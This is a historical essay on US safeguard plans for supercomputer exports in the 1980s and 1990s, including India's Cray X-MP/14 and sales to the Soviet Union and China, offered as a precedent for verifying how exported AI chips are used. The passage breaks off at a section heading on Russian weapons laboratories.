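# Safeguards on 1980s Cray supercomputer exports as a precedent for verifying how AI chips are used

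## How the United States came to sell supercomputers under supervision

In the 1980s the United States began to license the sale of supercomputers, the fastest general-purpose computers of their day, to countries it did not fully trust. As a condition of the licence, the buyer agreed in writing to restrict who used the machine and for what, to keep records of its work and to let outsiders check. American officials called these conditions a safeguard plan. The best-known case is the Cray X-MP/14 that India bought for weather forecasting and inaugurated in 1989. Exported AI chips now raise a similar problem. Finding out what an owner computes with a chip, which specialists call end-use verification, is harder than finding out where the chip is and who has it. Governments attempted end-use verification for the supercomputer sales.

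### One machine for forecasts and weapons

A forecasting model divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and applies the same equations for moving air, heat and moisture to every cell at each short step of time. Nuclear weapons designers do similar calculations for metal and hot gas under extreme pressure. Both jobs run faster on a vector machine like the Cray, in which a single instruction performs the same operation on a whole row of numbers. A Cray could produce a ten-day forecast for India in five hours, compared with more than 150 hours on lesser computers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*, from December 1986.

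William Schneider, an under secretary of state, listed nuclear weapons design and testing, anti-submarine warfare, and the directed-energy weapons of President Reagan's missile-defence programme as the uses that worried the US government, in a secret memorandum for the US State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985). Codebreaking was another worry. On nuclear weapons, however, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) point out in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, that engineers designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that a simulated explosion is of little use without data from real ones. A fast computer is more useful to a country that has already exploded a nuclear device, as India had in 1974, because it can spare the country further tests and help it hide its progress.

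Export rules also had to distinguish supercomputers from ordinary computers. In the 1990s American officials used MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which rates the hardware; the speed a machine reaches in practice varies with the work. Supercomputers before that decade were rated somewhere in the low hundreds of MTOPS. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence for anything above 195 MTOPS, and by 2004 a new desktop computer had 6,000 to 12,000. A given model has the same rating whether a weather centre or a weapons laboratory owns it, so a threshold could determine which sales needed a licence but not whether the buyer would use the machine to forecast weather or design bombs.

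A ban keeps the machine at home, but the exporting country loses the sale, some diplomatic goodwill and perhaps the whole market, if a foreign competitor steps in. If the country allows the sale without conditions, it has no say over the machine after export. Under a conditional licence, the manufacturer may ship the machine, but the buyer has obligations that last for years after delivery. If the buyer breaks them, the exporting government can withhold spare parts or the next licence, for example.

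### Sales to the Soviet Union

The idea of selling computers under supervision is older than the Cray. Mario Daniels's *Safeguarding Détente* (2022) traces it to computer sales to the Soviet Union, and his companion study, *Dangerous Calculations*, covers its origins from 1968 to 1974. Until 1971 the United States and its partners in CoCom, the committee that coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries, kept computers under a strict embargo. In the late 1960s the British firm ICL negotiated to sell two large machines to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov, then the site of the world's largest proton synchrotron. The Soviets wanted an American model even more, the Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600, which was up to 46 times faster than the biggest Soviet-made computer.

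American officials feared that exported computers would be diverted to nuclear test calculations. Diversion means the use of an exported item by a person, in a place or for a purpose that the licence does not allow. In November 1969 the Atomic Energy Commission sent the White House the first catalogue of safeguards, but Washington still refused the licence for the CDC 6600 in the summer of 1970 and vetoed the British sale that November. Edward Heath, the British prime minister, then took ICL's case to President Nixon. The State Department favoured a sale with safeguards, while the Defense Department opposed any sale. In May 1971 Nixon approved the sale on condition that Britain implement the safeguards.

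An expert panel had given him a rule of thumb that diverting less than about a quarter of the computer's capacity over two years or more would not be worth the Soviets' trouble. The panel thought the foreign specialists working at Serpukhov would probably notice a diversion of about a quarter, and it called the risk low, though not zero.

In March 1974 Henry Kissinger signed a secret directive, National Security Decision Memorandum 247, which turned the Serpukhov bargain into policy for large computers. Western specialists paid by the manufacturers inspected the machines, and records of the computations went to the US embassy for analysis. Sales contracts limited the stock of spare parts, without which a large computer would eventually break down. On terms like these, which varied from case to case, the government approved computers for the Kama River truck plant, the airline Aeroflot and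 the tourist agency Intourist, the last only after IBM had substituted a much smaller system. Moscow accepted these terms while refusing to allow international nuclear inspectors on its soil. Daniels attributes this to need, since the Soviets had no other way to get the technology.

The next large case began in August 1975, when Control Data applied to sell a Cyber 76 to the Hydrometeorological Center in Moscow, one of three world centres for processing weather data. The machine was more than sixteen times as powerful as the one at the truck plant. The company offered to station two employees at the center, write operating software that only its own analyst would hold, and monitor the machine from the United States over a communications line. In June 1976 a panel of 26 government experts concluded that no workable safeguards existed. They objected that the Soviets could run secret work in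 bursts of 100 milliseconds, which would be too short to detect but would add up to strategically valuable work.

Control Data replied that to steal even ten hours a month in bursts of a tenth of a second, the Soviets would have to run 12,000 bursts a day, which would show up in the logs. American nuclear work of this sort took about 450 hours. The company's argument rested on the total computing a weapons programme would need, while the experts doubted that anyone could catch a single run. The Commerce Department refused the licence on 23 June 1977, even though nobody disputed the civilian purpose. In six years, the standard of acceptable risk had tightened from a quarter of the machine to a tenth of a second.

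### The 1984 plan with Japan

Cray Research, an American company, introduced its first supercomputers in the mid-1970s. For some years, American controls were effectively enough to control supply worldwide, but that ended in the early 1980s when Japanese firms learned to build comparable machines. At a meeting on 16 March 1984, senior American officials decided to seek an agreement with Japan, which Schneider called "the only other manufacturer". The two governments agreed to make every foreign sale conditional on denying access to nationals of the countries that CoCom proscribed, including Chinese nationals. They kept the existence of the agreement secret.

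Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, describes the resulting Supercomputer Safeguard Plan as a loose set of informal guidelines. A working group under the Commerce Department negotiated with the manufacturers, and the plan covered exports to every country except the United States, Japan and Canada. The agreement with Japan was new because it also covered non-communist buyers such as India, whereas CoCom dealt with communist ones. The United States and Japan revised the agreement in 1986, 1990 and 1994.

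Schneider's memorandum also gives the reasoning behind supervision. Officials seemed to agree, he wrote, that scientists from the proscribed countries were unlikely to run military work on a Western supercomputer if they had reason to believe that someone was monitoring it. Without monitoring, they might take the chance, at least for work that no lesser machine could do. He cited no case to support this judgement. Awkwardly for Schneider, the United States had no such rule at home. Scientists from the proscribed countries had already spent hundreds of hours on American supercomputers, while Japan, according to the US State Department papers, had turned down some three dozen visa applications to honour its side of the agreement.

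### India's X-MP/14

India wanted a supercomputer to model the monsoon, on which most of the subcontinent's farming depends, and to issue forecasts four to ten days ahead. By March 1987, Reuters reported, it had been trying to buy one for more than two years. Reagan and Rajiv Gandhi, the Indian prime minister, were trying to improve relations during this period, and in 1985 they had signed a memorandum of understanding on advanced technology. Indian officials treated the computer as a test of whether the Americans were serious about improving relations.

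The State Department wanted better relations with India, and much of the opposition to the sale came from defence officials. They feared that the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier, might get access to the technology, or that India might use the machine for military work, possibly against Pakistan, an American ally. Negotiators spent about a year on security conditions before they initialled a tentative agreement in New Delhi in December 1986. The text was secret, but the Christian Science Monitor reported a widespread belief that the Americans had dropped demands that their own people operate the computer and that they be free to make surprise inspections. India had resisted both demands as infringements of its sovereignty.

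No one had yet decided which machine India would get. The Indians had asked for the latest models, and the government's head of computer development, N. Seshagiri, said that if the Americans were throwing older technology "into the garbage pit", India would not pull it out. India had also looked at a Japanese computer. In November 1986, the United States and Japan agreed on ground rules for competing for the sale, and the Americans soon complained that the Japanese had broken them.

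Reagan accepted the safeguards package in a letter that his ambassador handed to Gandhi on 25 March 1987 (National Security Archive 1987). He called the package a "satisfactory base" for the export but did not name a computer model. Within two days, newspapers reported that the offer was for a weaker computer than India had requested. Indian officials were openly disappointed, and the deal did not close until October.

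On 9 October 1987, days before Gandhi was due in Washington, the two governments signed one agreement for this computer and another setting guidelines for future sales. India had asked for a Cray X-MP/24 but accepted an X-MP/14, a model that Cray had previously sold only to Western allies and the Arabian-American Oil Company, the Los Angeles Times reported in *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. The first digit in each name is the number of processors and the second is the memory in millions of words, so India got one processor instead of two.

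The press described the machine as less sophisticated, and on 12 November 1987 a member of the upper house of India's parliament asked why the government had bought an inferior computer. K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, replied that the Americans had released the X-MP/14 or its equivalents, that they did not consider the X-MP/24 "releasable", and that the two used identical processors, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A* (1987). Singh was defending the government's purchase and had reason to present it favorably. If he was right about the processors, though, the refusal of the larger model limited how much computing India could do but did little to keep Cray's technology out of the country. Gandhi had written to Reagan that October that he hoped for a quick upgrade, in a letter also at the National Security Archive (1987).

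Published prices differ. The Monitor reported $15 million in December 1986, before the two sides had settled on a model, and the Los Angeles Times reported $20 million at the signing. Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice* (1994) gives 200 million rupees, but it also misdates the purchase by most of a decade. The $20 million figure is probably the safest, although it may cover more than the computer itself.

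The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi. The centre says the X-MP/14 was chosen in 1988 and formally dedicated on 25 March 1989, but gives no separate date for its arrival. It confirms that the machine had one processor and four million words of memory. A later newspaper report, Ahmed's *C-Dac, Cray Vie For Computer Deal*, calls it an XMP-216, which would have had a second processor and four times the memory, but the centre mentions no upgrade before it acquired a new Cray in 2001.

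The only source for when American supervision ended is *Fray over Cray* (Martin and Raghuram, 1996), an Indian magazine article, which reports that the computer was under direct US security until 1994. It does not say who provided the security or why it stopped. A second Indian purchase, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, had already collapsed in December 1992 after a two-year dispute in Washington over safeguards. Stuart Auerbach of the Washington Post described the dispute in an article reposted as *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

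### Proposals and approvals for China

China was a harder case because it was itself on CoCom's list of proscribed countries. In October 1968, American delegates told the committee that no computer under its controls should go there. *Computers for China* (Gong 2025) finds that by March 1975 CoCom had relaxed 41 of the 42 items on which it treated China more strictly than the Soviet Union, leaving only the computer. But from 1981 until the Tiananmen Square massacre of June 1989, the United States and its allies gave China access to higher levels of technology than they gave the Soviet Union, according to the US House Select Committee's *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC*.

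Supercomputers stayed outside that opening, at least in the mid-1980s. Schneider wrote in August 1985 that American restrictions prohibited their sale to any proscribed country, although his working group expected to reconsider China's position as relations improved. Policy had earlier been unsettled even for other computers. In *Presidential Decision Concerning Hyshare 700 Computer Sale to the PRC* (1983), a memorandum dated 5 February, the White House withdrew a week-old decision on exporting a Hyshare 700 computer to China and ordered a fresh review before the case went to CoCom. The memorandum shows that the sale was proposed but doesn't establish that the computer was delivered, and it is unclear whether the Hyshare counted as a supercomputer.

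The clearest approval dates from November 1993, when Washington decided to allow the sale of an $8 million supercomputer to China, Whitaker (1993) reported in *US lifts ban on sale of computer*. Washington had held up the sale in a dispute over Chinese missile sales to Pakistan, and allowed it as a gesture before the first summit between the two countries since Tiananmen. The date and price would fit a Cray for China's weather forecasters, but Whitaker did not name the maker or the buyer, or give any terms. His report therefore does not establish that safeguards like India's applied, or that the machine arrived.

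A speaker at a US Senate hearing in 1997, citing Commerce Department testimony, said that China had received 46 American supercomputers, with at least one at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Some of them may not have come with safeguards, because rules from 1996 let civilian buyers in China import many such computers without an individual licence.

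## What the safeguard plans required

*High-Performance Computing* (Goodman, Levin and colleagues, 1994) distinguishes between hard and soft controls in safeguard plans. Hard controls, such as a locked computer room, made forbidden work difficult to run, while soft controls, such as a log of who ran which program, left evidence if somebody ran it anyway. One of the five co-authors headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory of the kind the controls were meant to keep from using American supercomputers.

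The group described the strict plan that American rules then imposed on computers rated at 195 MTOPS or more. The hard safeguards required the owner to keep restricted nationals away from the machine, issue passwords sparingly, select which applications could run, and keep the computer disconnected from networks and remote terminals. The soft safeguards required staff to inspect the usage logs every day. The machine recorded how each program ran, how much processor time it took, how much data it moved in and out, and any attempt to gain unauthorised access.

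A more detailed list dates from January 1996, when the Commerce Department replaced the section of the regulations that Goodman and colleagues had cited. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) contains 36 numbered conditions. Officials chose from them for each licence, so few buyers can have faced all 36. The list came more than eight years after India signed for its Cray, but it covers nearly everything in the 1994 description, in enough detail to follow a job through the machine.

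### Getting a program to run

The plans required the computer to be in one secure building. The buyer had to post security staff there and limit entry to the minimum number of people needed to maintain and run the system. The manufacturer had to do all the maintenance and keep representatives on site, or readily available, to guide the buyer's staff. These representatives had to keep a minimal stock of spare parts in a store that only they could enter, and account for every part.

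Nationals of seven countries, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea, could not access or use the computer without American permission, and nobody could run work for them. The 1984 agreement with Japan had also barred Chinese scientists, but by 1996 the computers could be exported to China, where a ban on Chinese nationals would have made no sense.

A prospective user then needed an account approved by a committee of technical experts, at least one of whom worked for the manufacturer. At a university, specialists from each department that used the machine first reviewed the request and decided how much computing the project should need. Security staff assigned the password with a manufacturer's representative present, and changed it at unpredictable intervals. Only the manufacturer's staff could alter the password system or read the source code of the operating system, the software that ran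 all the other programs and kept the logs. This restriction was probably among the most important, because an owner who could rewrite the operating system could falsify the records that every later check relied on.

Users' programs ran in one of two modes. In development mode, users could write, change and test programs once staff had verified that the application matched the agreed purpose, but the system capped their computing power. In production mode, they had the full machine but could not change the program. Before a program could enter production mode, the security staff and the manufacturer's representatives had to certify that it served an approved use, and any later change needed fresh approval. A forecaster could experiment freely on a small scale, while a weapons designer would have had to make do with the capped computing power or get a program past the certifiers, who might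 not have recognised what it was for.

A licence could also cap the processor time the owner used each month. Like the rule of thumb from Serpukhov, this cap works without anyone understanding the programs, but it doesn't prevent forbidden work that fits within the limit.

By 1996 the rules on outside connections were looser than those of the strict plan, which banned them entirely. The owner could link the computer to an outside network, or place a terminal outside the facility, if the Commerce Department gave permission. An outside terminal needed a dedicated line and the same physical security as the computer. Staff had to check the user's identity before each session, and the terminal could use only minimal computing resources. Data from outside first passed through a separate processor, so that staff could examine it before it reached the main machine. A weather centre would have had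 a lot of data to pass through that processor, because it takes in observations from all over the world.

### Records, inspections and breaches

The usage log recorded at least the user, the date and time, and the amount of system time for every job. A second log listed the authorised users with the name and purpose of each project, and a third recorded security events. In production mode, the operating system also recorded how each program behaved, to build a statistical profile of it. A forecasting model that runs every morning should have much the same profile each day, so a changed program might stand out even if it kept the same name.

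The buyer's security staff read the usage logs daily and kept them for at least a year. They could halt a job in progress and inspect its output, and they took random samples of data for later checks. They and the manufacturer's representatives reported monthly on the machine's use. An outside consultant, whom both governments approved and the buyer paid, audited the computer every quarter. The department's paperwork estimate, also in the Federal Register, allowed an average of five minutes for each log and half an hour for each monthly report, which suggests the work was mostly routine record-keeping.

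Although the list restricted users' remote connections, the manufacturer could also have its own electronic line into the machine to inspect work in progress and audit completed jobs remotely. Control Data had offered to monitor the Moscow weather computer in much the same way in 1975.

American officials or the manufacturer could inspect the site at short notice, at least once a year. This was a form of post-shipment verification, which checks where an exported item is and how its owner uses it. Inspectors could examine source code, machine code, and input and output data, both on the computer and in the stored samples. This access could show much more about what a program computed than the logs alone. Inspectors could also compare old logs with the licence and ask whether each user had a legitimate reason to be there.

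A buyer who suspected a violation had to report it immediately to its own government and to the manufacturer, which had to tell the Commerce Department. A user who misused a password lost access. For the buyer, a violation "might constitute grounds" for suspending or ending the licence, withholding spare parts that had not yet shipped, or refusing further licences. None of the 36 conditions obliged the buyer to return the machine. The threat to withhold parts mattered because the manufacturer did all the repairs and kept few spares on site. But the machine might run for months before breaking down, and a short weapons calculation would finish well before then.

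### What is known of India's terms

How much of this India accepted is mostly unknown, because the agreement was secret. The general plan was also still informal in the 1980s, so the conditions of 1994 or 1996 may not have applied to the sale.

The best-documented term is a limit on use. In May 1992 The Times of India reported that scientists had been unable to use the weather centre's Cray for "urgent calculations" on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles, and the Indian press blamed "American highhandedness". Auerbach's article, in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery*, recounts the story. Cray officials had pointed to it as proof that safeguards worked, just after the company lost its second Indian sale over them. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Indian newspapers had no reason to flatter Cray. Martin and Raghuram likewise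 write that the United States had blocked the use of Crays in Indian space and nuclear research.

A ban on users from communist countries very probably also applied, since the 1984 agreement with Japan required one for every foreign sale.

The evidence on American staff is harder to reconcile. Martin and Raghuram say the machine was under direct US security until 1994, but The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1986 that Washington was believed to have dropped its demands for American operators and surprise inspections. Both could be true if Cray's staff guarded or advised without operating the computer, as the 1996 list allowed, and if inspectors gave some notice, but this is a guess. No public source documents the daily log checks, two program modes, monthly reports or quarterly audits for India; they are known only from the general rules.

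### The later standard plan

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export licensing office, later published a shorter model plan for buyers to sign. The text of this "standard" plan is on a BIS web page from after April 2006, *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*. The plan was for countries in Computer Tier 3, a group that in 1996 had included China, India, Israel, Pakistan and Russia. About 90 percent of licences for Tier 3 countries included it, according to BIS guidance for exporters.

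The buyer promised not to use the computer for nuclear explosives, for missiles or drones that could deliver weapons of mass destruction, or for chemical or biological weapons plants. It also promised not to use it for national security work that the exporting government had not authorised, or for nuclear fuel or heavy water plants in countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The buyer needed permission to transfer the machine to another owner, even within the same country, or to upgrade it beyond its licensed performance.

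BIS assessed an upgrade by the total performance of the finished system, which by then it measured in weighted teraflops, the unit that had replaced MTOPS. If a buyer with a computer rated at 0.70 weighted teraflops wanted to add 0.50, the application had to be for a machine of 1.20. Otherwise, a buyer could have assembled a powerful computer from several small purchases.

Many of the soft controls remained. The buyer had to monitor security around the clock, keep usage records for two years instead of one, and admit American inspectors at short notice. But the buyer's staff now had to inspect logs only "to the extent necessary", not every day. The standard text no longer required the quarterly consultant, the two program modes or, most importantly, the manufacturer's representatives in the computer room. The buyer's own staff now assigned the passwords, judged the programs and read the logs.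 BIS could still add stricter conditions for a riskier buyer or a more powerful machine.

BIS required even less of most commercial buyers, only a signed certification. The 1996 rule had already provided for lighter terms for computers used only for banking, insurance, reservations, retail sales, mailing lists or inventory control. An airline clerk who books a seat through such a computer sends it data but cannot make it run a new program.

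The standard plan defined computational access as the ability to create, load or run a program, including the powers of a system administrator. Fetching stored data or sending transactions to an approved program did not count. The plan prohibited remote computational access, which meant exercising the same ability from another location, unless BIS gave permission.

If BIS permitted remote access, the owner had to keep an audit trail of every user. BIS warned that each remote site with full access might need its own signed addendum. A single plan, signed by the head office or the system administrator, covered a large company's branches if they could run only certain business software. Universities, research institutes and military buyers faced closer scrutiny, especially if they wanted remote users.

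None of these terms applied to a computer below the threshold for a plan. The Risk Report's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site* describes a Cray that American reviewers had voted against selling because, according to the company, the site was off-limits. In late 1995, the United States stopped treating machines under 7,000 MTOPS as supercomputers. The Cray no longer needed a security plan, and the sale could go ahead even though Americans still could not enter the building.

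### Reading the logs in Beijing

One person, Zaphiris Christidis, has publicly described reviewing these logs. He worked for IBM in China, where he tuned large computers for the national weather service, the China Meteorological Administration. When IBM installed its fastest system there, the export licence required a US citizen to check how the Chinese used it, and he got the job. He told The Next Platform, a trade publication, that he became "sort of like a supercomputer policeman". The standard plan has no such condition, so if his account is right, this licence carried extra terms.

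Every time a program ran, the system logged details such as the running time and the name of the program file. Every three months, Christidis gathered the entries, sorted them by user and by application, calculated statistics and wrote a report. He sent it to IBM's office in Washington, which passed it to the government. Occasionally, officials from the US embassy or the Defense Department visited the centre to ask what he thought the Chinese were doing with the machine. He never saw anything that looked remotely suspicious.

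In three months of sorted entries, a stranger's account or a long job that matched no known forecast would be fairly easy to spot. But the entries do not contain the equations a program solved or the data it used, and Christidis pointed out that nobody gives a nuclear weapons program a revealing file name. Someone who ran forbidden work under a forecaster's account, with an ordinary file name and running time, would have left a log much like everyone else's. In the interview, Christidis described sorting logs but did not mention examining source code, which the 1996 rules had allowed inspectors to do. A quarterly review could also come up to three months after the misuse.

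Christidis knew the weather programs well from years of tuning them, and he said he had all the logs and "all the keys". He was therefore a better judge than a visiting inspector would have been, but he was not disinterested, because his employer was selling the computers. He is also the only witness, and his evidence concerns an IBM system much later than the Crays of the 1980s.

Some of the article's numbers are wrong. It describes a 21-teraflop computer in China in 1994, when no machine had reached one teraflop. It also rates the IBM system at about 40 MTOPS, below the Crays of the 1980s, but the system's stated speed of 1.65 petaflops would equal more than a billion MTOPS. These errors do not affect the description of the log reviews, but they are a reason not to rely on the article for technical information.

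### The requirement in current rules

Regulators kept the safeguard plan requirement when they removed the rules that created it. In April 2006, the Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) announced the removal of the regulations' section on high-performance computers. The same amendment moved the plan requirement to a list of special instructions for licence applicants, as paragraph (c)(2) of Supplement No. 2 to Part 748.

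The safeguard plan requirement was still in US export regulations in 2026. BIS's official text of *Part 748*, current to 17 May, requires anyone applying to export a high-performance computer to a Tier 3 country to include a safeguard plan signed by the end user. The requirement also covers exports to Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria, transfers within a country, and parts that upgrade an existing computer. On 8 July, eCFR's *§ 748.8 Unique application and submission requirements*, part of the government's online code, still directed applicants to these special instructions. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, an unofficial copy, had the same wording for the plan requirement when the site last checked it on 26 August.

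The next two paragraphs of the supplement cover AI chips and equipment that contains them. Applicants must submit a purchase order and state the total processing performance of what they want to ship. In January 2026, BIS amended the same supplement to add conditions for selling certain AI chips to China (Federal Register, 2026). Paragraph (c)(2) does not mention AI and gives no performance figure for a high-performance computer, so it is unclear whether a rack of AI servers needs a safeguard plan too.

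## How well the safeguards worked

A supervised sale could go wrong in four ways. The buyer could run forbidden work, the inspectors could miss it, a buyer could refuse the terms, or the government could stop imposing them. There is little evidence on the first two because few people outside the machine rooms saw what the computers were doing. Licence disputes, audits and congressional hearings provide much more evidence on the last two.

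### Keeping forbidden work off the Cray

No misuse of India's weather computer has come to light. The best evidence that the safeguards stopped anyone is the story of the engineers who unsuccessfully asked to use the computer for work on a combat aircraft and missiles. Auerbach (1993) retold this story from the Indian press in *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears*. If the story is accurate, a hard control kept people without an approved purpose from using the computer, even for work they considered urgent. But these engineers openly said what they wanted to compute. A weapons programme trying to hide its work would more probably have borrowed a forecaster's account, and nobody knows whether that would have succeeded.

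Other Indian organisations behaved as if they could not use the Cray. According to Martin and Raghuram, the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre and a defence research group built their own supercomputers for strategic work because the Americans had blocked the Cray's use. They would have had less reason to do so if they could have secretly used the weather centre's machine. But the restriction applied only to that one American machine, so it did not limit the rest of India's military computing.

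Nuclear weapons designers may not have had much use for the Cray. *High Performance Computers*, from the U.S. House Select Committee's inquiry into technology transfers to China, gives rough estimates of the computing power needed for nuclear weapons work. It places India among countries with some test data and an intermediate design, for which the range is 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A 1980s supercomputer reached only the low hundreds. The ranges are loose and do not cover work on aircraft or missiles, but they weaken the inference that only the safeguards kept bomb designers from using the Cray.

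### Telling one program from another

In 1994 Goodman and colleagues proposed that Russian buyers start with harmless applications, such as drug design or astronomy, and earn permission for more sensitive ones. They put weather prediction in a middle group because it had some indirect military relevance. They conceded that earlier attempts to separate permitted from forbidden work on the same machine had suffered from "the difficulty of carefully monitoring and distinguishing between applications" as they ran. This concession carries some weight because they wanted supervised sales to expand.

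A monitor may not be able to tell forecasts from simulated explosions by their running time or memory use, because the calculations are so similar. To be confident, an inspector has to read the program and its data, and know enough physics to recognise both kinds of calculation.

American inspectors were not equipped to verify how exported computers were used. In *Export Controls* (1998), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Commerce Department checked these computers. Officials at the nuclear weapons laboratories told the auditors that it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used and that the inspectors had no computer-specific training. Experts could determine the use by reviewing data inside the machine, but this would be costly and intrusive.

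By then, the department's officials said, they no longer reviewed computer logs, though they might have done so in the past. They had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring. In their view, monitoring a safeguard plan was ultimately the exporter's job. The government therefore made little use of several of the strictest conditions in its own 1996 regulations. The later log reviews in Beijing were also left to the exporter, and an IBM employee carried them out.

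The department still made post-shipment visits. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), its guidelines told officials to record the serial number, look for upgrades, ask who had remote access, and notice whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. These checks help establish where a computer is and who controls it, but they reveal little about what it computes. In the first year of a new inspection law, officials completed checks on 104 exported computers and reported all of them as favourable. A favourable result meant that an official had seen the machine and found nothing inconsistent with the terms of its export.

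Passing an inspection is strong evidence of compliance only if inspections catch most cheating. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 100 of 1,000 buyers cheat and inspectors catch one cheat in ten. They catch 10, so 90 of the 990 buyers who pass are cheating. That is about 9 percent, compared with 10 percent before the inspections. If inspectors caught nine cheats in ten, the share among those who passed would fall to about 1 percent. The real detection rate is unknown, but the weapons laboratories' comments suggest that it was low for hidden programs.

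When the department reported 104 good results, one check was still unfinished. That check found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user in violation of the export rules, and the department opened an investigation.

### A second Cray for India

India accepted supervision in 1987, after about a year of bargaining, but did not accept it again. Around 1990 Cray built a $10 million X-MP, serial number 1205, for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. According to a trade newsletter's summary of the Post article (Halan 1993, *Unable to Buy a Cray, India Builds Its Own Supercomputers*), the American government proposed stationing Cray representatives at the institute to make sure that nobody used the machine for weapons development, and India balked. Arms control specialists in Washington delayed the licence further, and India eventually tired of waiting and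 withdrew.

Accounts of the timing differ. Auerbach, writing in March 1993, describes a two-year dispute that ended the previous December. Johnston, writing five years later, says Cray requested the licence in 1990 and the deal collapsed in 1993 after four years of review, which does not add up. December 1992 is the better date because Auerbach was writing only three months afterwards, and 1993 may be when the collapse became public. If Cray did request the licence in 1990, the request was pending for two to three years, and the dispute over safeguards could have taken up two of them.

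Cray could not find another buyer for the machine, whose technology was by then 11 years old. In March 1993 it was in the company's Wisconsin factory without its outer casing, and staff were using its insides to test replacement parts.

India, meanwhile, built its own supercomputer, the Param. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government body founded in 1988, spent 300 person-years and 370 million rupees on it, according to Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993). An advanced Cray cost up to 300 million rupees. C-DAC introduced the Param in October 1991. It had up to 256 ordinary processors working in parallel, instead of a few very fast vector processors. The early models used transputers, British microprocessors designed to be linked together. Manufacturers had made more than a million transputers by 1994, and Goodman and colleagues considered them difficult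 to control.

Auerbach reported that the latest Param cost about $350,000 and was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had agreed to buy. The comparison probably overstates the Param's practical speed. The newsletter's figure of six billion operations a second is a theoretical peak, and a parallel machine comes near its peak only if programmers can divide the work efficiently among the processors. American officials later estimated the series' performance at about 2,000 MTOPS but could not get access to test it.

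American exporters thought the United States had brought the loss on itself. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story" for both trade and nonproliferation, since India could use the Param in its nuclear programme without restrictions and sell it to anyone. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, said the government had "essentially created competition" for American manufacturers. She thought Cray's product was better, but not by enough to outweigh India's anger at losing control over how it was used.

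Gary Milhollin, director of the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a group that campaigned for tighter export controls, thought the policy had worked. He argued that a man's ability to make his own pistol was no reason to sell him an assault rifle. Other advocates told Johnston that the delay had postponed secret weapons work. They also argued that American firms had not lost the market to foreign rivals, because India would not have needed to build a computer if it could have bought an equivalent one elsewhere.

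The dates do not fit the exporters' version well. C-DAC began work on the Param about two years before Cray applied to export serial 1205, so the dispute over that machine cannot have prompted the project. India's disappointment at getting a smaller Cray than it had asked for in the first sale is a likelier cause. The Param was on sale more than a year before India withdrew, and it probably made withdrawing easier. As for competition, C-DAC had 14 buyers by early 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany, but GAO found in 1998 that India still built such computers in small numbers and to a lower standard than the leading suppliers.

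Milhollin's position was also hard to support, because nobody produced evidence that the institute would have used the Cray for weapons or that going without it slowed any project. Any time the refusal gained was short. The American rules had changed by 1996, when the Digital Equipment Corporation shipped a supercomputer to the same institute. *Made in America* (1998), an opinion article in The Washington Post, reports the shipment and describes the institute as a key missile research site.

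### Higher thresholds and fewer plans

By 1993 ordinary office workstations were reaching the 1992 threshold of 195 MTOPS, and their manufacturers complained. The Clinton administration announced that autumn that it would raise the threshold to 2,000 MTOPS. After lobbying by the government's arms control agency, the threshold that took effect in February 1994 was 1,500, according to Johnston.

In October 1995 the administration announced a much larger change, which took effect the following January. It sorted countries into four tiers, with the limits that the U.S. House Select Committee sets out:

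| Tier | Countries | Licence required above | Safeguards possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Japan and Western Europe | No licence required | None |
| 2 | 106, including South Korea and most of Latin America | 10,000 MTOPS | 20,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | 50, including China, India, Pakistan and Russia | 2,000 MTOPS for military and weapons-related buyers; 7,000 for civilian ones | 10,000 MTOPS |
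| 4 | 7, including Iran, Iraq and North Korea | Virtual embargo | Not applicable |

By 1996, a civilian buyer in India or China could import a computer 35 times as powerful as the 1992 threshold without a licence or a safeguard plan. The exporter, which wanted the sale, decided whether the buyer was civilian. GAO found that approved licences for these computers fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. Between January 1996 and September 1997, American companies sent 77 such computers to China and 19 to India, all without individual licences.

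The administration relied heavily on a Stanford University study whose lead author was the same Seymour Goodman. The study concluded that computers of up to 4,000 or 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that this figure would reach 7,000 by 1997. The auditors objected that the study offered no empirical evidence for this and never estimated what control would cost. They found that third-tier countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

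The auditors had the better case about 1996, but Goodman was right that the threshold had to rise, because any fixed limit would have caught more ordinary machines every year. The government could still have raised it more slowly. In 2004 the licensing office, BIS, required exporters to report on computers shipped to the third tier only if they exceeded 190,000 MTOPS, nearly a thousand times the 1992 threshold.

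### Russian weapons laboratories

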